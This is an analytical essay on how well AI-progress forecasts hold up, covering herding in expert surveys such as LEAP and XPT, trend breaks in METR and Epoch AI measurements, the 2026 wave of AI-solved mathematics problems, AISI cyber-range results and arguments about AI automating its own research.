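Whether exchange-rate forecasters appear to herd depends heavily on the test used. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied monthly forecasts for nine currencies up to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. Comparing forecast revisions with the current consensus suggested herding in 86% of cases. But forecasters may not have known the current consensus when they answered, and using the previous month's consensus reduced the figure to 44%. A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, and mostly exaggeration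 in the rest. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most differences between forecasters to differing beliefs and noise.

Herding is therefore a doubtful explanation for why economists miss recessions. It may contribute, but because data arrive late and recessions are rare, forecasters would probably miss about as many even if they all ignored the consensus.

### Signs of herding in AI surveys

Respondents to ESPAI and LEAP have little reputation at stake, because the published results describe groups and don't list who forecast what. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, whatever they forecast, and adds prizes for accuracy. A researcher who would hesitate to predict a breakthrough at a conference can predict one in these surveys without embarrassment.

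LEAP's members can still learn from one another. Murphy and colleagues note that members can compare their forecasts with other people's once the results are out. When the organisers repeat a question, anyone who has read the earlier results knows the earlier consensus. If members who had been far from that consensus then moved closer, this would look like herding. But Clements's warning would apply, since random errors in their first answers would have the same effect.

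The spread of LEAP's forecasts is evidence against strong herding. Murphy and colleagues combine the experts' answers into one distribution and split its variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' mean forecasts

The second part makes up about half of the total, but it would be close to zero if experts were reporting little more than the consensus. A quarter of experts gave a median forecast of 9% or less for the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and another quarter gave 30% or more. Opinions on mathematics were further apart. A quarter of experts put the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 above 81%, while another quarter put it below 30%.

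LEAP's members also disagree more on questions about the distant future, where individuals know least and would have the most reason to copy one another. For working hours, disagreement accounts for 35% of the variance in the forecasts for 2025 and 47% in those for 2030. The standard deviation of the experts' mean forecasts rises from about 3 to about 15 percentage points.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of different professions, and these were rarely statistically significant. Most of the disagreement is between people in the same profession. This suggests that experts are not simply copying others in their own profession, which would make the professions differ more.

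The XPT put more pressure on its participants to agree. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that participants worked through four stages from June to October 2022, partly in teams and with prizes for persuasive explanations. Agreement might have been a good outcome if the better arguments had won, but AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

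An eightfold gap remained after months of debate, so it is unlikely that everyone was drifting towards one consensus, but each group could still have been following its own members. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their agreement may partly reflect those conversations, or an approach they shared before they met.

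Metaculus makes copying much easier because it displays the crowd's forecast. Relying on that forecast is sensible for visitors who want to be accurate, since most of them know less than the crowd. But the site then adds their answers to the crowd's forecast as if they were new evidence. Suppose the displayed date for some event is 2035, and news persuades everyone that 2029 is more likely. If they all answer halfway between 2029 and the displayed date, it moves to 2032. Two more rounds move it to mid-2030 and then late 2029. The published forecast therefore takes several rounds to reflect news that everyone understood at once.

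The Metaculus dates for the Riemann hypothesis crept forward in a similar way, but this doesn't show that users were copying one another. Forecasts that nobody had updated would also have slowed the change, and so would users who doubted that progress would continue. To separate these explanations, Metaculus could hide the crowd's forecast from a random half of its users and compare how quickly the two halves respond to news.

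### Questions that the panel itself will settle

Some of LEAP's questions give panel members a direct reason to think about the consensus. One describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best human minds and workers. People might disagree even in 2030 about which scenario came closest, so the institute plans to ask the panel that December and treat the votes as the answer. Members therefore have to predict what percentage of the panel will choose each scenario.

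Someone who is certain that progress will be rapid, but expects only 40% of the panel to agree, should answer 40%. That is an honest answer to the question, so it isn't herding in the usual sense. But the question rewards people for predicting what their colleagues will think, and a member who recognises a turning point long before everyone else gets no credit for it.

The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, then showed why a share of votes is not a probability.

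A simplified version of titotal's example, with only two possible outcomes, shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a respondent thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% will choose it even if it isn't. If the respondent's own probability of rapid progress is p, the expected share of votes is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

LEAP scores this type of answer by squared error, so respondents do best by giving the expected share. A respondent who believes rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer 36%, and one who answers 23% believes the chance is about 4%. On these assumptions, the original report would have overstated the average expert's belief more than fivefold.

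But many respondents probably didn't answer the question as written. It is more than three pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. Anyone who thought they were giving a probability may have meant 23% literally. Nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer, so the result is a poor guide to what the experts believed.

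After an exchange with titotal, the institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, defended asking about the panel's vote. He argued that it lets the institute score forecasts on a subject with no agreed measure, and separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what the wider panel is likely to conclude. He also thought the problem did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the other findings could stand, but recommended asking for each person's own probability as well as something the institute can score.

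The XPT had already tried something like this on questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers rewarded accurate predictions of other people's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants could hold an unusual view without pretending that others shared it.

The results also show the danger of treating knowledge of the consensus as forecasting skill. The top fifth of AI experts at predicting other people's forecasts, only five people, gave a median extinction risk of 0.24% by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Weighting forecasts by these scores would have lowered the estimate of extinction risk without any evidence that the lower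 figure was more accurate.

LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depends on the panel's opinion. The question is whether more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it can cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

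The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. People who quote these dates can easily leave out the condition. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that it happens by 2050, if it happens at all, gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts also gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 if it happens at all, or about 20% overall. These combined figures are rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

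This question avoids confusing votes with probabilities because experts give the chance of a majority, not the size of the vote. But the date they forecast is the year most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be later than the year AGI arrives. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040. The committee that dates American recessions avoids this problem by recording when each one began. LEAP could do the same by asking the panel, once a majority agrees, when AGI first existed.

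### How shared error shrinks a panel

Even a panel with no copying at all can be much less informative than its size suggests. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error of variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be v/n. The panel is therefore as accurate as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

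effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Size of panel | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 (ESPAI in 2023) | 2,778 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation r of 0.5, a panel of 300 is worth about two independent forecasters. Adding thousands more makes almost no difference, because the effective number of independent forecasters can't exceed 1/r.

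LEAP's wide disagreement doesn't rule out a correlation that high. Think of each person's error as a shared part plus a personal part. The correlation is the shared part's fraction of the total variance:

r = shared variance / (shared variance + personal variance)

The correlation between forecasters' errors reaches 0.5 when the panel's average typically misses by as much as its members differ from one another. The experts' mean forecasts for working hours in 2030 have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the panel's average also tends to miss on questions of this kind by about 15 points, it is only as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters, despite the experts' disagreement.

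The survey form itself can lead forecasters into the same error. LEAP gives everyone the same background figures, including an estimate that generative AI was assisting with 2% of working hours. A later version of the study behind that estimate gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% by 2030, nine times the 2% starting figure. The same ninefold rise from 4.1% would give 37%. The low starting figure may also partly explain why the panel's forecast for the end of 2025 was too low.

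On FrontierMath, most of the panel's forecasts for 2026 were more than 60 points too low. The experts disagreed by much less than that, and on such a question the correlation between their errors is far above 0.5. LEAP will need many more results than this one before anyone can estimate the usual correlation.

When the correlation is high, the choice of respondents matters more than their number. Cutting the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 would make a 300-person panel equivalent to nearly ten independent forecasters instead of two. At 0.5, no amount of extra recruitment could achieve that. Laboratory staff who have seen unreleased models are the obvious people to add, though LEAP has had trouble recruiting them.

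## Whether AI progress jumps or follows trends

When a whole panel of experts shares an error, collecting more answers from the same panel won't reveal it. Their forecasts can be checked against past trends, but only if AI progress keeps following those trends. AI progress has been measured for only a short time, so researchers studying how often technologies depart from their trends have mostly looked at older technologies.

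### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, explosives and chess programs. The researchers measured a jump by how many years early it arrived:

size of jump = (new record − old record) / past gain per year − years since the old record

Suppose a record of 600 has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later somebody sets a new record of 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than a century. Many came from patchy data, where nobody could say what the past trend was. Ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the trend:

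| Event | Record | Approximate size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | 400 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 years |
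| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 years |
| The material YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 years |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found at least one large, clear jump in about a third of the trends studied, and put the chance of a jump in any given year at about 0.1% per trend. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

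Several of the ten jumps happened when a steadily improving technology became good enough for a new use. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but ships held the transatlantic speed record until a plane could fly the 1,600 or so miles nonstop. Alcock and Brown did this in 1919 at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record jumped in a single day after 16 years of gradual progress in planes. The missile of 1957 shows this more clearly, because a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and can cross an ocean only if it is already travelling at around 7,000 knots. Grace points out that anyone comparing the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted this jump. A smooth trend in one measure can therefore make a sudden change in another predictable.

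Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to its overall purpose. They often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

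The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship sizes. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for this.

The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no jump of ten years or more. This is weaker evidence that AI progress is smooth than it seems. The researchers had only two years of earlier image-recognition results to compare with AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made the field famous. Ten years is also a strange threshold for a field that improves as fast as AI, where a jump of one year could astonish everyone who follows it. If time horizons double every 131 days, a ten-year jump means 28 doublings at once, which would take a model from three-hour tasks to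 tasks of about 90,000 years.

### Christiano's case and Yudkowsky's

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, made the best-known case for continuous change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, competition among many well-funded teams will have produced a slightly worse one that is still extremely valuable and already in use. He made the claim testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

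Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, expects sudden change. His favourite example is human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He also cites nuclear reactors, where a tiny change in design can determine whether a reaction dies out or keeps growing. It dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly fewer than one more on average, and grows if each sets off slightly more than one.

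Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than technology, so an easy improvement in general intelligence could go unused for a very long time. AI companies aim directly at useful abilities and will adopt these improvements as they find them. Nuclear weapons fit his view too, since hardly anyone spent money on them before the Manhattan Project.

Yudkowsky answers that companies can aim only at what they know how to measure. Benchmark scores may rise smoothly, he says, but nobody knows beforehand which score corresponds to which dangerous ability. He also doubts there will be much economic warning, because regulation and slow adoption can hold back output until very late.

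AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is closer to Christiano's view. It considers any particular large jump in technology quite unlikely and finds the arguments that AI is an exception unconvincing, though it doesn't rule them out.

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found one forecast on which they disagreed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems did so in July 2025, which neither man had expected. The result was about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, so a reader who had been undecided should now favour his view by two to one, which is a small shift.

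Yudkowsky can accept that the trends are smooth and still say that the events people care about don't appear on any of the curves, so much of the dispute is not about smoothness. Testing his claim means taking a sudden event and checking whether any curve could have been used to predict it.

### Emergent abilities

At first, many abilities seemed to appear suddenly in language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere described "emergent abilities", which larger models have but small ones lack, and which can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 across a wide range of sizes were very bad at adding three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was much better.

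Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these abilities were a product of the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer that earns credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability s, independently of the others, its chance of earning credit is s¹⁰. As s rises from 50% to 80% to 99%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the published score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they used a rule that did, the arithmetic scores improved smoothly.

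All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, but users often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with nine of its ten digits correct is still wrong, a proof with one invalid step fails, and a program with one serious error may not run. Partial credit helps forecasters anticipate when models will start getting whole answers right, but the effect on users is still abrupt.

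Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's error at predicting text fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that giving small models extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than before. They used this to predict, on some tasks, when the ability would emerge in models without the extra training that were trained with up to four times as much computation. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict some jumps a little beyond the largest model tested.

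### The acceleration since 2024

The clearest trend break in AI so far came in 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, and in late 2025 it reported that the best models had been improving nearly twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the release of reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reported the break well over a year after it began, partly because a lasting change of pace is hard to distinguish from a few months of unusually fast progress.

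METR's time horizons also began to grow faster. METR hires skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and runs an AI model on the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a curve is then fitted to the model's chance of success against the time people needed, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks, which put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. The older tasks had given 165 days for the same period.

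The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 only because the tasks changed, and METR (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it uses. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. That is 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at the trend's rate, so METR could not be sure from one measurement that a new model was five months ahead of the trend.

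A forecast depends heavily on the doubling time it assumes. At the start of 2026, the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. Doubling every seven months would take it to about 16 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every 131 days would take it to about 34. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes having allowed for some speed-up and forecast 24 hours. Within about a month, new results had made that look too low.

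METR's series can't settle whether progress sped up again later in 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test is running out of hard tasks just when detecting another trend break would be most useful.

The evidence of a further speed-up is better in computer hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend.

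An apparent jump may shrink once the fitted curve allows for acceleration, as with the *Great Eastern*. If growth is accelerating, a trend line with a constant doubling time will always fall below the newest results, and each one will look like a small jump. METR tested a faster-than-exponential curve on models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better, but few of those models came from after the 2024 break.

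### How a smooth trend produces sudden success

Even with no jump and no trend break, a task can go from almost impossible to almost routine in a fairly short time. Let x be the number of doublings by which a model's time horizon exceeds the length of the task, so that x is negative if the task is longer than the horizon. A simple version of METR's curve gives the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

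With the horizon doubling every four months, success on a task of fixed length goes like this:

| Month | Horizon divided by task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⅛ | 5% |
| 4 | ¼ | 12% |
| 8 | ½ | 27% |
| 12 | 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 2 | 73% |
| 20 | 4 | 88% |
| 24 | 8 | 95% |

Going from 5% to 95% success on a task takes about six doublings, or two years. Nothing unusual happens in that time, but somebody who checked only at the start and the end would report that AI had gone from failing the task to mastering it.

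In this formula the odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of about 2.7 with every doubling. When p is small, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so p almost triples. A rise from 2% to 4% takes 0.7 of a doubling, or just under three months, and a rise from 10% to 20% takes 0.8, or just over three months. Todd says he had missed this similarity when his early forecasts came out too low. A rise from 10% to 12% takes less than one month.

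Suppose a forecaster sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in three months and extends the trend in a straight line. This predicts about 12% a year later and about 21% two years later, while the formula predicts 46% and 94%. The straight line looks cautious and sensible, and it will be roughly right for the first few months.

Real scores on FrontierMath looked much more like the curve. The best score rose by 39 points in 2025, from 2% to about 41%, and by another 53 points in the first nine months of 2026, to 94%. The pace in points per year nearly doubled. The natural logarithm of the odds rose by 3.5 in 2025 and by 3.1 in those nine months, or about 4.2 per year, which is a much smaller speed-up. Continuing the 2025 pace on this scale would have given a forecast of 91% for September 2026.

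That forecast benefits from a lucky starting point. OpenAI's o3 had already scored about 25% in December 2024, and a trend starting there would have given only about 59% by the end of 2026. Two points are a poor basis for any trend, but both forecasts are far above Todd's 32%.

METR's measured curves are flatter than the formula's. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and about 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of just over half per doubling. At that slope, the climb from 5% to 95% takes ten or eleven doublings, or about three and a half years at four months each. But such a curve averages over many tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Success at any single task therefore probably rises more steeply than the average,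 which would give less warning to anyone watching one particular threshold, such as a famous theorem or the security of one network.

### The solved problems of 2026

Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that AI progress follows trends. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says that the events of autumn 2026 have no precedent in the history of science, and that the closest parallel is what Go players went through after AlphaGo beat the best of them. A year earlier, the headlines had been about AI systems matching gifted schoolchildren at the Olympiad.

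However, the wave of results built up over most of the year. When Epoch AI launched a benchmark of unsolved problems, its *FrontierMath* page said AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had, and noted that AI had already solved several posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By July, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI had made important contributions on its own, including one on Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge* lists the results that followed within weeks: a counterexample to a 30-year-old conjecture on 23 July, a counterexample to a 153-year-old conjecture on 30 July, and ten results from OpenAI on 1 August.

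The largest batch came on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in it, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. About 63% of the 372 are full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. The success rate was about 9%, still near the bottom of the curve above. If, for illustration, the model's odds of success had grown by a factor of 2.7 every four months, the same 4,000 problems would have yielded about 145 results in June, 55 in February and 20 the previous October. Steady growth in the odds would have looked like a sudden jump after months of few results.

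So many results also appeared on one day because OpenAI published them all at once. According to Leech and colleagues, each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so the number of results depended partly on how many problems OpenAI chose to try.

Some measured trends gave warning of the wave, but others did not. At the start of May, the official count of AI solutions to Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems was still one or none. A short list of hard problems gives poor early warning because a model that solves 1.4% of problems will probably solve none on a list of 20, but about 55 on a list of 4,000.

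No trend indicated that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in particular was near. METR places a task on its scale by timing people who complete it. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody knew how far it was beyond the models' ability. The proof came soon after its nearest precursor. The timeline in Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz describes, begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Claude had given up on the problem as recently as August.

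Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that selection can't explain the success with the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named that problem in advance, more than any other, as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. Selection here would mean that AI companies try thousands of problems and the public hears about the ones that happen to suit AI. He is right that nobody picked this problem afterwards. It could still have suited AI unusually well, but it is one fixed target, and a model that had failed at it in summer helped to prove it in autumn. This supports his side of the argument with Christiano, because the curves for mathematical ability were fairly smooth and still didn't show when the most famous event would come.

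### The hardest cyber test

AISI's cyber tests give a cleaner example because the institute ran several models against the same target, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through, while the two newer models broke through in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error made the test somewhat easier than intended.

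The change from no successes to only successes could reflect a smaller jump in ability than it suggests. A model that succeeds 76% of the time will win 11 runs in a row about one time in 20. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed, say, ten times, its true success rate could have been as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would also fail every run about one time in 20. On the logistic curve, 26% and 76% are only 2.2 doublings apart, or about ten months of progress at AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. OpenAI released the two models within about half a year of each other, so GPT-6 Astra was probably ahead of the trend, but perhaps by months rather than years.

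Other tests of the same two models suggest a gain of about that size or smaller. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a security company that grades models on challenges at several levels. The last column converts each rise into doublings on the curve above.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
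| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |

The conversion is rough because nobody has measured the slope of the curve for these tests. Still, the change looks large but partial on graded tests and total on Zero Energy.

AISI's earlier results show how this happens. "The Last Ones" is an easier simulated network that takes 32 steps to break into. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times in ten. If an attacker has the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps, it needs a 90% chance per step to finish 3% of the time and a 96% chance to finish 30% of the time. With a 99% chance, it finishes 72% of the time. As with the ten-digit sums, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing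 the whole attack.

There were several warnings before a model beat Zero Energy. AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time in February, then seen Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceed the new trend, gains it called jumps. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" capability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal. Anyone following these results had reason to expect that some model would beat Zero Energy before long, but they could not have predicted from the trends that the next model would do it.

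A test is most useful as a warning when models can partly succeed at it. Earlier AISI networks had a weak route built in, so the institute could count a model's progress along a fixed list of steps. Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes it more realistic but makes it harder to tell how close a model is to getting through. Irregular's top level, Elite, has the same drawback for now. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored zero on it, though their abilities may differ greatly.

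## What forecasters expect if AI automates AI research

Anyone who extends a trend in AI progress assumes that the research behind it will continue at roughly its usual pace. So far, people have done most of that research, including inventing training methods, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI systems take over more of this work, better AI will speed up research, which will produce better AI, and trends measured while people did the research will be a poor guide to what follows.

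### The feedback loop and its bottlenecks

Suppose each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, speeds up research so that the next year's worth takes a third less time. The first takes 12 months, the second eight and the fifth less than two and a half, so five years of progress arrive in about 31 months. But the easiest improvements usually come first. If each year's worth also takes 50% more work than the last, the two effects cancel out (12 × ⅔ × 1.5 = 12) and progress continues at the old pace.

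Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI ask how much faster AI would improve if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, worked on it. They think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

The main argument against an explosion is that other things would hold research back. Testing an idea takes computing power and time, and people still have to decide what to build and which risks to accept. If b is the share of research time that AI can't shorten, and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

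overall speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

If b is a half, AI that works ten times faster speeds up research by a factor of only 1.8, and even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. Tripling the pace requires b to be below a third, and a tenfold speed-up requires it to be below a tenth. But AI could shrink b by choosing experiments that yield more information per hour of computing.

ESPAI's respondents gave the sceptics some support in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. On that view, a huge supply of AI researchers would help less than a huge supply of computers. But unusually many respondents answered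 0% or 100%, so some may have misunderstood the question.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If he is right, automated researchers would speed up the main source of those gains. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of it could still limit how many ideas those researchers can test.

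### ESPAI's intelligence explosion

ESPAI has asked about an "intelligence explosion" in every published round. In one question, respondents read the feedback argument, which concludes that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years, and estimate how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct". In the other two, they predict what the world will be like at fixed times after HLMI. The table shows the median answers.

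| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

About 300 people answered each question in 2023. The medians barely changed in seven years, while the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. The questions assume that HLMI has been achieved, and expecting it sooner need not change what respondents expect to happen afterwards, so the stable medians don't necessarily mean that respondents were slow to revise their forecasts.

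Tying the explosion to HLMI is a more serious problem, because the feedback loop requires only machines that are good at AI research, not machines that can do every task. An AI that can't install electrical wiring could still improve a training method. Multiplying together the 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and the 20% chance of explosive progress two years later gives 2% by 2029, which leaves out any acceleration that begins before HLMI. METR (2026) made a similar criticism of an Anthropic risk report, saying it had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

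Survey respondents also expected AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 12 years, or about 2035, and to research and write one in 19 years, or about 2042.

### The 2025 pilot

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about acceleration without assuming that HLMI had already been reached. They surveyed only eight experts and ten superforecasters. METR chose the experts for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and says they don't represent AI specialists in general.

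For the main question, the forecasters gave the probability that "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and better algorithms by measuring how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

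| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Pace triples before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. However, nearly all of the change in forecasts came from the superforecasters. The experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5% in response to such striking news. They may have already expected it or thought it mattered little, but a median can also hide people moving in opposite directions. Learning that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have given both groups little new information, since many already expected it by 2027.

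If a panel of experts also agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts thought a tripling was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

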